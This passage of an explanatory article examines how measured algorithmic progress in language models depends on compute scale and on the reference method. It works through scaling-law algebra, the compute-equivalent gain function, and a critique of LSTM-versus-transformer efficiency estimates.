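# How Measured Algorithmic Progress in AI Depends on Compute Scale and Reference Level

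## What does it mean to say that one training method is ten times more efficient than another?

Algorithmic progress in AI is improvement in the methods developers use to train models, as opposed to growth in the computing power they use for training. These methods include the design of the network, the procedure that adjusts it during training, and the rule for dividing computation between a bigger model and more text. Researchers usually measure this progress by how much computation a newer method saves. If it reaches the same result as an older method with a tenth of the computation, they call it ten times more efficient. From many such comparisons they estimate a rate, such as a doubling of efficiency every eight months, and some forecasters extrapolate that rate.

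This way of counting treats efficiency as a property of the method alone. In November 2025, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, a team based mostly at MIT, disputed this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They argued that the size of an efficiency gain depends on how much computation the training run uses.

### Compute, loss, and the curve that joins them

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) counts about two operations per parameter per token for making the prediction and about four more for working out the correction, so compute is roughly 6 × parameters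 × tokens. Google DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which by this formula took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

Loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-ten chance would have a loss of 2.3, and one that always gave it a one-in-five chance would have a loss of 1.6. Two models' losses are comparable only if both were tested on the same text, split into tokens in the same way.

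No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is not fully predictable. For example, many names could follow the words "my sister is called". *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced Chinchilla, therefore includes a constant in its formula for the loss and identifies it with the entropy of natural text, meaning the unpredictability of the language itself. This constant is the irreducible loss. The rest is the reducible loss, and more compute or a better method can reduce only this part.

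A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as compute, model size or data grows. For compute the usual form, which *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) also uses, is

L = E + A / C^α

where L is the loss, C the training compute, E the irreducible loss, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. The constant α is the scaling exponent. It sets how steeply the loss falls, and in language models it is small. Kaplan and colleagues, who left out E, found an exponent of about 0.05 for well-allocated compute, so that ten times the compute cuts the loss by only about 11 percent. If one subtracts E and plots the rest against compute with logarithmic scales on both axes, the curve becomes a straight line and α is its slope.

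### The gain as a horizontal distance

Each training method has its own curve of loss against compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the irreducible loss is 2.00 and that every tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the reducible loss with either of two methods. The new method has a lower loss than the old one at the same compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss with the old method | Loss with the new method |
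|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 4.00 | 3.60 |
| 10¹⁹ | 3.60 | 3.28 |
| 10²⁰ | 3.28 | 3.02 |
| 10²¹ | 3.02 | 2.82 |

Suppose the old method needs 10¹⁹ FLOP to reach a loss of 3.60 and the new one needs 10¹⁸. The new method is then ten times more efficient at that loss. This factor, called the compute-equivalent gain, is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. On the chart, it is the horizontal distance between the two curves at a loss of 3.60. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used the measure to compare improvements that otherwise have little in common, such as teaching a finished model to browse the web and prompting it more cleverly.

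The saving in compute is tenfold on every row, but the vertical distance between the curves shrinks as compute grows. The new method lowers the loss by 0.40 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and by only 0.20 at 10²¹. Someone who looked at the loss alone might wrongly conclude that the new method becomes less valuable as models grow.

The algebra shows why. If the two methods share E and α and differ only in the constant, A for the old and A′ for the new, then setting their losses equal gives

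compute-equivalent gain = (A / A′)^(1/α)

and the compute C has dropped out. The formula also shows how touchy the measure is. In the example α is about 0.097, so the ratio of the constants goes to roughly the tenth power. The new method's reducible loss is 20 percent lower than the old one's at equal compute, and that makes a gain of 10. Had it been 18 percent lower, the gain would have been under 8, and with 22 percent it would have been 13. Small errors in a measured loss, or in the exponent, turn into large errors in the multiplier.

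Effective compute is actual training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If the new method is ten times more efficient, a run of 10¹⁸ FLOP with it has an effective compute of 10¹⁹ FLOP, because it is equivalent to a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP with the old method. An effective compute figure therefore has meaning only relative to a named older method.

### From a multiplier to a rate

When methods keep improving, researchers describe the pace either as a yearly factor or as a doubling time, the time in which algorithmic efficiency doubles and the compute needed for a fixed result halves. The two are the same information. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, then

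doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

and in the other direction g is 2 raised to the power of 12 divided by the doubling time. A factor of 3 a year is a doubling every 7.6 months. A doubling every 8 months is a factor of 2.83 a year, and 10× a year is a doubling every 3.6 months.

The conversion works for anything that grows by a steady factor, including the compute that developers use. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, reports that training compute for the leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, which is a doubling every 5.2 months. It is easy to confuse this growth in spending and hardware with growth in algorithmic efficiency, because both are expressed in the same units and both contribute to effective compute.

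### The eight-month estimate

The best-known figure for language models comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. For comparison, Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer hardware, has a doubling time of two years.

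In an earlier study of image recognition, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured such a number directly by re-implementing popular published models. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving roughly every fifteen months. Ho and colleagues instead combined past published test results with 25 evaluations of their own, covering 231 language models. Each model had a known size, amount of training data and publication date, and the scores came from standard bodies of text (two sets of Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older collection). They then estimated statistically how much of the improvement over time the growth in models and data could explain, and credited the rest to algorithms. The algorithms' share also includes gains from better data, because the method cannot separate the effect of a cleaner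 dataset from that of a cleverer way of using the same one.

Their main formula starts from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, which splits the reducible loss into a part due to limited model size N and a part due to limited data D:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here α and β are separate exponents for size and data. Into this formula Ho and colleagues put the passage of time. They replaced N with an "effective" model size, N multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the publication date, and they did the same for D with a second factor. (In the version they preferred they also dropped E, which their data could not pin down, and checked that this did not change the doubling times in practice.)

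Suppose that by some date the factor for model size has reached 2 and the factor for data has reached 3. A model of that date with N parameters and D tokens then has the loss that the starting year's methods would have reached with 2N parameters and 3D tokens. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the older run would have needed 2 × 3 = 6 times as much compute. This sixfold gain depends only on the date, so it is the same for small and large models published on the same day.

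From this model, Ho and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They tried around 90 variants of the formula, and the ten that best predicted held-out data gave a combined estimate of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6. The rounded estimate is eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months, which means a gain of anywhere from 1.8× to 5.3× a year. Compounded over nine years, that range widens to between about 200× and about 3,000,000×.

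Ho and colleagues' own extrapolation lies between those extremes. They calculated that algorithmic progress from 2014 to 2023 improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Actual compute grew about a million-fold in the same years, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. The revised version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues gives the 22,000-fold figure for 2012–2023, though doubling every eight months over those eleven years would give about 93,000.

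In February 2026, Anson Ho gave a newer estimate of the speed of algorithmic progress in an Epoch AI newsletter. His best guess was around 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×. This covers all of training, including the stages after a model's first training on text, which the 2024 study left out.

### Parallel curves

All of these figures assume that a method has the same compute-equivalent gain at every compute scale. This is true only if the method's curve is the old curve shifted sideways, which makes the two lines parallel on the logarithmic chart. The invented example had this property because both methods' reducible loss fell by a fifth with each tenfold increase in compute. Ho and colleagues' formula has it because a given date multiplies every compute budget by the same factor. Ho said in the newsletter that the standard picture of a curve shifting to the left "assumes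 that the lines are parallel". The core estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which measures capability by test scores instead of loss, also assumes that progress shifts the line without changing its slope.

Assuming that a gain is the same at every scale lets someone measure it on models that cost a few dollars to train and quote it for models that cost hundreds of millions. But the assumption has odd consequences for small models. If the 22,000× gain held at every scale, a result that took 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2014 would have needed only about 4.5 × 10¹³ in 2023, which a machine doing a trillion operations a second finishes in under a minute. Ho and colleagues did not believe this followed from their work. They pointed out that no gain of that size appears in their data, that some innovations might do little or nothing for small models, and that they had no compelling evidence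 that modern methods could let very small models match much larger ones. They also fitted some versions of the formula with exponents that change over time, but their headline figure does not come from one of those.

The largest design change in the period, from the long short-term memory network (LSTM) to the transformer, is the natural place to look for curves that are not parallel. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) introduced the LSTM, which reads a text one token at a time and carries a memory forward, using learned gates to open and close access to that memory. LSTMs prevailed in text generation until 2017, according to *xLSTM* (Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues, 2024). *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) then introduced the transformer, in which each position in a text can draw directly on other positions through a mechanism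 called attention. Because the transformer does not read step by step, training can process all the positions at once. Nearly all current language models are transformers.

If the transformer's curve is steeper than the LSTM's, and not just further to the left, the horizontal distance between them grows with compute. The transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM then depends on the compute budget, so it is unclear what a doubling time of eight months would measure.

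## How can an efficiency gain depend on the scale at which it is measured?

Sorting a list is the textbook example of an efficiency gain that depends on scale. A simple sorting method takes about n² steps for a list of n items, while quicksort takes about n log n on average. If one ignores constant factors and uses base-2 logarithms, quicksort reduces the number of steps by a factor of 100 for a thousand items, 50,000 for a million and 33 million for a billion. The gain grows with the length of the list even though neither method changes. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, started from this comparison and noted that deep learning has no obvious counterpart to n, because it looks for approximate solutions and the difficulty of a task has no clear measure. They therefore measured the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

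In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) showed how much the gain from a better algorithm can depend on problem size. From 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers, they collected 113 families of algorithms from across computer science, each a set of methods for the same problem. They measured improvement by dividing the number of steps an older method needs at size n by the number a newer one needs at the same n. For nearest-neighbor search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, the improvement is 15-fold at n = 100 and about 4-million-fold at n = 100 million.

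The median algorithm family improved by 6 percent a year for problems of size one thousand, 15 percent for size one million and 28 percent for size one billion. These rates correspond to doubling times of about twelve years, five years and under three years, though all three come from the same history of discoveries. At size one thousand, only 18 percent of the families improved faster than computer chips did, compared with 43 percent at size one billion.

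These figures leave out constant factors, but for classical algorithms this mostly doesn't matter. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed fuller step counts for 65 percent of their algorithm families and found almost no general tendency for constants to grow. In some cases, though, a method whose step count grows slowly may have such a large constant that it takes more steps than its alternatives on every realistic problem. Sherry and Thompson mention a line of matrix multiplication algorithms that, as far as they know, nobody has ever implemented for this reason.

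Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, thought it plausible that as models grow, researchers switch to methods that scale well, even if these do worse than the old ones at small sizes. They cite an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy gave a miniature vision transformer the same compute as a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits, and the transformer did badly.

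### From one multiplier to a function

To allow for this, Gundlach and colleagues replace the single compute-equivalent gain with a function of compute. Take an old method, a new method and a measure of performance such as loss. The compute-equivalent gain function, or CEG function, is the function f for which

the old method with compute C performs exactly as well as the new method with compute C / f(C)

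at every C where such a match exists. If f(10²⁰) = 50, then 10²⁰ FLOP with the old method buys the same loss as 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP with the new one. The usual multiplier is the value of f at a single C. Quoting it without the C does no harm if f is constant.

The form of f follows from the two scaling laws. Suppose that both methods have the same irreducible loss E and that each has its own constant and exponent for the rest. At matching budgets the reducible losses are equal:

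A_old · C^(−α_old) = A_new · (C / f)^(−α_new)

Solving for the new method's budget gives

C / f = (A_new / A_old)^(1/α_new) · C^(α_old/α_new)

and dividing C by this gives

f(C) = (A_old / A_new)^(1/α_new) · C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

If the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero, so the curves are parallel and the gain is constant. If they differ, the gain is itself a power law in compute. Even a small difference can have a large effect over the many orders of magnitude that training budgets span. If the old exponent is 0.09 and the new one 0.10, the gain f grows as C^0.1, which is a rise of only 26 percent for each tenfold increase in compute, but a factor of ten between 10¹⁴ and 10²⁴ FLOP.

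### What the function can look like

Changing the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, seems to give a constant gain in at least one case. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of several sizes with AdamW, long the standard optimizer, and with stochastic gradient descent, an older and simpler one. The slopes of the two scaling curves hardly differed. The revised version of their paper estimates AdamW's gain at 1.67×, and within the range they tested, one can quote that number without specifying a compute budget.

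If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute. Their fits for the LSTM and the transformer have this form. Such curves must also cross, and below the crossing the new method is worse. Ho and colleagues warn that LSTMs and convolutional networks can be more efficient than transformers at small scale. An appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the equivalent case for test scores, in which an innovation makes capability rise more steeply with compute and so adds more at a large budget than at a small one. Testing for this would require comparisons at fixed budgets of very different sizes, which the paper leaves for later work.

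Gains can also shrink with scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers after carefully tuning each one. The fastest treat a layer's parameters as a matrix instead of adjusting each number separately. On models with 0.1 billion parameters, AdamW needed 1.4 times as much training text as these optimizers to reach the same loss, but on models with 1.2 billion it needed only 1.1 times as much. A power law fitted to a shrinking gain falls below 1 if extrapolated far enough, which would make the new method less efficient than the old one.

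Extrapolating this decline would be rash, though. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports that on models of 1.2 billion parameters, a modified version of Muon, a matrix-based optimizer, was 20 to 30 percent faster than AdamW, compared with about 10 percent for ordinary Muon. The modified version's lead also grew with longer training. "Scale" is ambiguous here, since the earlier decline appeared as models got bigger, while this growth appeared as one size of model trained on more text.

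A gain can also fall and then rise as compute increases. Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues gave different rules for dividing compute between model size and data, and Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the compute saved by switching to the later rule. The formula gives a gain of about 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, almost exactly 1 near 10¹⁹, 3.4 at 10²² and 7 at 10²³. Someone who compared the two rules only at 10¹⁹ FLOP would therefore have found almost no benefit. The gain never falls below 1 because the formula assumes that the later rule is optimal. It falls and then rises because the loss under the earlier rule is a sum of two power laws, one that falls quickly and one that falls slowly. If the loss under each rule were a single power law, the gain could not change direction.

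Finally, the gain may have no finite value. Suppose the old method levels off at a loss of 3.0 however much compute it gets, while the new method reaches 2.5. The old method can't match that with any amount of compute, so the gain at a loss of 2.5 is infinite or undefined. Erdil and Besiroglu raise this problem for image recognition, where early models might need arbitrary amounts of compute to reach the accuracy of recent ones. Hernandez and Brown give a milder example, in which simply scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute or worse. They advise looking at the whole curve of performance against compute when a comparison produces an astronomical multiplier.

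The value of an improvement to a classical algorithm also depends on the size of the problem. Going from 2^(2n) steps to 2^n steps cuts the work by a factor of 2^n, but at n = one billion, both versions need far more steps than any computer could run. Sherry and Thompson count such an improvement as zero.

### A compute level is also a performance level

Some studies of algorithmic progress compare methods at a fixed compute budget, and others compare them at a fixed threshold, such as a certain loss or the accuracy of a famous older model. These two choices are not separate sources of variation, because for any one method the loss falls steadily as compute rises, so each budget corresponds to exactly one loss and vice versa.

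The fits published in the revised version of Gundlach and colleagues make this concrete. They come from small models trained on web text, with the irreducible loss set at 1.9:

| Method | Constant A | Exponent α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Historical transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |

The historical transformer is a model built to resemble the 2017 design. According to its fitted curve, an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would have a reducible loss of 39.7 × (1.3 × 10²²)^(−0.067) = 1.31 and a total loss of 3.21. The gain over an LSTM trained with that much compute is therefore the same quantity as the gain at a loss of 3.21.

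In terms of the reducible loss, the gain is proportional to that loss raised to the power −(1/α_old − 1/α_new). For these fits the power is about −3.7, so each halving of the reducible loss multiplies the transformer's gain by about 13. Choosing a stricter threshold or a bigger budget moves the comparison in the same direction along the same curve.

A loss determines how much compute each method needs to reach it, but a gain stated at a compute budget is ambiguous unless the method using that budget is named, because methods can reach different losses with the same compute. With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the LSTM reaches a loss of 3.21, while the historical transformer would reach 2.71 according to its own fit. "The gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP" could therefore refer to the gain at either loss.

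### Whose compute is held fixed?

Sorting has the same ambiguity. In a trillion steps, the simple method can sort a list of one million items, while quicksort can sort about 29 billion. Quicksort takes 50,000 times fewer steps than the simple method on the shorter list and about 800 million times fewer on the longer one. Either figure could be called the saving "at a trillion steps", because on each list one of the two methods takes a trillion steps.

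For the LSTM and the transformer, suppose first that the LSTM has the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The formula for f gives

f = (39.7 / 74.9)^(1/0.089) × (1.3 × 10²²)^(1 − 0.067/0.089) ≈ 234

so the transformer needs only about 5.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to do as well. Now give the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP to the transformer and ask how much more the LSTM would need. Solving the same equation for the LSTM's budget gives

gain = (39.7 / 74.9)^(1/0.067) × (1.3 × 10²²)^(0.089/0.067 − 1) ≈ 1,400

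so the LSTM would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These are calculations from rounded published fits, and they extend those fits far beyond the small runs behind them. But they use the same two curves and the same nominal budget, and the answers differ by a factor of six. At smaller budgets the discrepancy is smaller:

| Compute held fixed (FLOP) | Gain if the LSTM has this budget | Gain if the transformer has this budget |
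|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7 | 14 |
| 10¹⁹ | 40 | 130 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 234 | 1,400 |

With power laws, the gain at fixed new compute equals the gain at fixed old compute raised to the power α_new/α_old, which is 1.33 here. If the exponents are equal, this power is 1 and the two conventions agree, so researchers who assumed parallel curves may have had little reason to specify which convention they used.

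Gundlach and colleagues define the CEG function with C as the old method's compute, and their formula for the two allocation rules follows that definition. Yet the revised paper's headline figure for the transformer is 1,309×, which is close to the 1,400 found with the transformer's compute fixed and far from the 234 found with the LSTM's compute fixed. Rounding in the published constants and exponents cannot explain the difference, because it leaves the LSTM-fixed figure between about 130 and 410 and the transformer-fixed figure between about 600 and 3,300.

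Their fit for a more modern transformer (86.2 and 0.093) gives a gain of about 365× with the LSTM's compute fixed and 3,600× with the transformer's compute fixed. The revised appendix reports a total gain of 3,360×, which is again closer to the second figure. So the headline gain seems to hold the new method's compute fixed, contrary to the paper's definition. Under that definition, the transformer's gain would be about six times smaller.

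Both conventions are valid because they answer different questions. Fixing the old method's compute shows how little compute is now needed to reproduce an old result. Hernandez and Brown did this when they measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet. Fixing the new method's compute shows how much compute the old method would have needed to reach a recent result. Davidson and colleagues' original procedure for calculating the compute-equivalent gain also starts from the improved model's compute.

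Calculating effective compute also requires the gain at fixed new compute, because the calculation starts from a run with the new method. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in actual compute by a 25-fold efficiency gain. They had measured that gain at AlexNet's level of performance, but their definition of effective compute concerned scaling up 2012 methods to 2018 capabilities. They thought 25 was probably too low, mainly because it left out the compute needed to reach capabilities that no earlier system had.

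The choice also affects how gains combine. If f₁ describes the step from method 1 to method 2, and f₂ the step from method 2 to method 3, the total gain at fixed old compute is

f₁(C) × f₂(C / f₁(C))

because the second improvement applies to a budget that the first has already cut. In the LSTM example, the step from the historical to the modern transformer is worth about 1.97× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, but only 1.56× at the 5.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP that the historical transformer needs to match the LSTM. Multiplying 234 by 1.97 gives 461, about a quarter more than the true 365. Anyone who adds up a decade of innovations can avoid this error by reading every gain at the same loss, where the factors multiply exactly.

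## How much does the transformer's advantage over earlier networks grow with compute?

To measure how the transformer's gain changes with compute, Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of small language models on C4, a large collection of cleaned web text. The first family consists of single-layer LSTMs. The second, the "Retro" transformer, is the historical transformer from the fits above. The third, the "Modern" transformer, adds four changes that developers have made to the design since 2017.

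Each family has eight sizes, with widths from 32 to 256 (the width is how many numbers a layer uses to represent a token). The transformers have from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs have from 1.6 million to 11.2 million. The transformers get deeper as they get wider, from 2 layers to 16, while every LSTM has one layer.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, can determine whether a run succeeds, so the team tuned it separately for each family, with equal effort, at four or more sizes. For the other sizes, they chose it from the trend between learning rate and width. They trained on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual recommendation, so that no run would stop before its most efficient point.

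Each training run produces a curve of loss against compute. For each model family, the team kept the points with the lowest loss at each level of compute, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the points from 10¹⁶ FLOP upward. In the revised version of the paper, the exponents are 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the Retro transformer and 0.093 for the Modern transformer. Ten times more compute therefore removes about 14 percent of the LSTM's reducible loss and about 19 percent of either transformer's.

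At a loss of 5.3, which the Modern transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, its gain over the LSTM is 7.9×. At a stricter threshold of 4.4 the gain is 29×. Extrapolating to the compute that notable models used in 2017, the revised version puts the transformer's gain at about 77×. (The first version gave 6.3×, 26× and 91×.)

The published fits for the Retro transformer give almost the same figure, 78×, if the transformer has a budget of 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the paper's compute frontier in 2017. The gain falls to 27× if the LSTM has that budget instead.

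### How far the data reach

Only the first of these three gains is measured at a loss that both kinds of network reached. According to its fitted curve, the LSTM needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4. The largest LSTM in the experiment has 11.2 million parameters, and training it on 40 tokens per parameter takes roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. In his newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho likewise puts the LSTM runs of the first version under 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 29× gain therefore relies on extrapolating the LSTM's curve to more than twenty times the compute covered by its data, and the 77× gain on extrapolating it to more than a thousand times. Even the 7.9× gain depends somewhat on the fits, since Gundlach and colleagues get 5.9× when they read the gain from individual training curves.

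The LSTM's exponent also comes from a narrow range of compute, starting at 10¹⁶ FLOP and ending before 10¹⁷. Even over a full factor of ten, the LSTM's fitted loss falls from 5.26 to 4.78. With the Retro transformer's exponent it would have fallen to 4.64, so the difference in exponents changes the loss by only 0.14 at the upper end of the range. That is still well above the noise, if Kaplan and colleagues are right that runs differing only in their random seed vary by about 0.02.

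The difference is probably real, but it need not be a difference in exponents. Suppose the LSTM had the same exponent as the Retro transformer, 0.089, but a higher irreducible loss of 2.67. Its curve would match the fitted line at both ends and differ from it by only 0.003 in the middle, far too little to detect. The two explanations have very different consequences at large scale, however. If the LSTM has a higher irreducible loss, no amount of compute would bring its loss below 2.67, and the transformer's gain would eventually become infinite.

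Ho describes the paper as "heroically extrapolating" and reports, from a conversation with Gundlach, that the project was short of compute. The paper argues that its experiments are only slightly smaller than those in which researchers first explored many of these innovations. This is a fair defense of the small-scale measurements, but it doesn't justify the extrapolation.

### Estimates from translation

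Older estimates of the transformer's gain come from machine translation, the task on which Vaswani and colleagues first tested it. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown calculated that the transformer needed 61 times less training compute to match the performance of Seq2Seq, an LSTM translation system published three years before the transformer. The gain over GNMT, which Google published only one year before the transformer, was 9×.

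GNMT was also built from LSTMs, but it had an attention mechanism that let it look back at the source sentence. It translated better than the LSTM network behind the 61× figure, so the 9× was measured at a higher level of performance. If both gains were measured against the same LSTM, a gain that rises with scale should be larger at the higher level. The 9× is smaller because the reference algorithm had improved.

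*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calculates a compute gain of 20× to 50× from the results Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017. The smaller transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and at least matched an earlier system that used 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a gain of 23×. The larger one used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ and performed about as well as a system that used 1.2 × 10²¹, a gain of 52×. At those two amounts of transformer compute, the fits by Gundlach and colleagues would give gains of about 90× and 175×.

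The translation figures are three to four times lower, but they do not measure the same thing. The 52× figure compares the transformer with ConvS2S, an ensemble of convolutional networks rather than LSTMs. An ensemble averages the output of several separately trained models, so its training compute is the sum of theirs, which makes the transformer's gain look larger. But a convolutional network may have been a stronger baseline than an LSTM, which would make the gain look smaller.

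According to Gundlach and colleagues, Ho and colleagues' statistical study of language models attributed a gain of about 60× to the switch to the transformer. Apart from the 9× over GNMT, these estimates lie between about 20× and 60×, well above the 7.9× measured on tiny models. They are much weaker evidence of how fast the advantage grows with compute, because each compares different systems at one or two points.

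### Is the LSTM a fair baseline?

A badly trained LSTM would make the transformer look better than it is. But better training would remove the growth in the transformer's gain only if it helped the LSTM more at large sizes than at small ones. If a new setting made the LSTM 7.9 times more efficient at every size, for example, the transformer's gain would disappear at a loss of 5.3 but would still be 3.7× at a loss of 4.4.

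Researchers in the 2010s usually trained LSTMs with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network so that it does not memorize a small dataset. Gundlach and colleagues took most of their LSTM settings from *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017), which recommended dropout. They tested it on an LSTM of width 64, tuning the learning rate both with and without it. The loss was 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without, so they turned it off, which favored the LSTM. Based on the LSTM's fitted curve, extended to such high losses, changing this one setting lowered the loss as much as using about eight times the compute would, which matches the transformer's entire measured gain at small scale.

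The team gives three reasons for using a single LSTM layer. Melis and colleagues had found one layer best for LSTMs of about 10 million parameters. In the team's own tests, one layer was noticeably better than two at both the smallest and the largest size. The choice also agrees with *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021), which found that LSTMs for speech do best with one layer for every 256 units of width.

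This is good evidence for the sizes in the experiment, but the same rule gives four layers at a width of 1,024. Extrapolating the one-layer curve to that size therefore describes an LSTM that nobody following the rule would build, and it may overstate the transformer's gain. Droppo and Elibol also gave their LSTMs residual connections, shortcuts that carry a signal around a layer and make deep networks easier to train. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain LSTM because they wanted a design that would have been available in 2012.

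Small models raise a further problem, because most of their parameters are in the table that translates between the network's internal numbers and its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. By Droppo and Elibol's formula, an LSTM layer of width 256 has about half a million parameters, only 5 percent of the 11.2 million in the largest LSTM. The 16 layers of the largest transformer hold at least 12 million of its 29 million. So as the models grow, the transformer uses a rising share of its computation in its layers, while the LSTM still uses nearly all of its computation on the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left such parameters out of their counts because including them obscured the trend with model size. In a much larger LSTM, the recurrent layer would account for more of the computation, and the slope might well be different.

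**Sequence length.** All the models read text in sequences of 128 tokens. The transformer learns from all 128, but the LSTM's training procedure traces errors back through only 32 at a time, so the LSTM isn't directly trained to remember anything for longer than that. Gundlach and colleagues again followed Melis and colleagues and give no other justification. The 32-token limit probably hurts the LSTM, but the short sequences could also hurt the transformer, whose strength is supposed to be using distant text. Nobody has repeated the comparison with longer sequences, so the net effect is unknown.

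The team admits that undiscovered tuning settings could shrink the gap between the LSTM and the transformer, or even change the scaling slopes. They found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, and the field took years to learn how to scale transformers well. They also say their results agree with other studies. The Modern transformer's exponent does fall within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) found, but this doesn't show whether the LSTM was tuned well.

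### Why a transformer might gain more from compute

Sanderson and colleagues consider parallel processing the transformer's key benefit. The LSTM is a recurrent network, so it has to read a text step by step, even in training.

Parallel processing reduces training time, not the number of operations. It helps explain why developers could train very large transformers, but it can affect the measured gain only indirectly. For example, slow training leads people to shorten the LSTM's training sequences to 32 tokens.

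Access to distant text is a more plausible explanation. In an LSTM, information from 100 tokens ago has gone through 100 memory updates, any of which may have overwritten it. A transformer can look up the old token directly, but it has to compare every token with all the earlier ones, so the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that this overhead is why LSTMs can be more efficient at small scale.

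The size of the memory also matters. An LSTM layer of width 256 carries 512 numbers from one token to the next, however long the text is, so it has to discard information before processing the later text that determines what was useful. A 16-layer transformer of the same width keeps two sets of 256 numbers per layer for every token it has processed, or about a million numbers after 128 tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, with a context of 1,024 tokens, and compared the loss at different positions. LSTMs predicted early tokens as well as transformers with the same number of parameters, but did worse on later tokens. The transformers' predictions improved along the context, and the improvement was steeper in larger models.

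If larger models get more out of distant text, a network that has trouble using it would fall further behind as both grow, and the transformer's advantage would rise with compute. This is only a hypothesis, because Kaplan and colleagues compared the two designs by parameter count and did not fit a compute curve for the LSTM. It also does not explain why the slopes already differ in an experiment where no sequence is longer than 128 tokens.

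### Does architecture change the exponent?

The closest independent test of the difference in slopes comes from speech. Droppo and Elibol of Amazon Alexa trained LSTMs and transformers on 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands to predict the next fraction of a second of sound. The exponents for compute were 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the transformer, so halving the reducible loss takes about 64 times as much compute with an LSTM and 34 times as much with a transformer. The LSTM was better at small sizes, so the curves cross.

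Both curves also approached the same irreducible loss, 0.306. This is evidence against the LSTM having a higher irreducible loss, at least for speech. The recordings are private and the task is not language modeling, so the numbers do not apply to text. But a different team found the same kind of difference with different data and multi-layer LSTMs.

Other studies have found that network design hardly affects the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite two. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) found the same exponent for LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, a related design. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) found little difference in the exponent between several transformer designs for translation and a hybrid of transformer and LSTM. Theoretical work has also mostly traced the exponent to properties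 of the training data.

These findings conflict with the LSTM result less than they seem to. Hestness and colleagues compared two recurrent networks, so they did not test the step to the transformer. And both studies measured how the loss falls with more data, which is not the same as how it falls with more compute. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, where α is the exponent for model size and β the exponent for data, the best division of compute between the two gives

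exponent for compute = α × β / (α + β)

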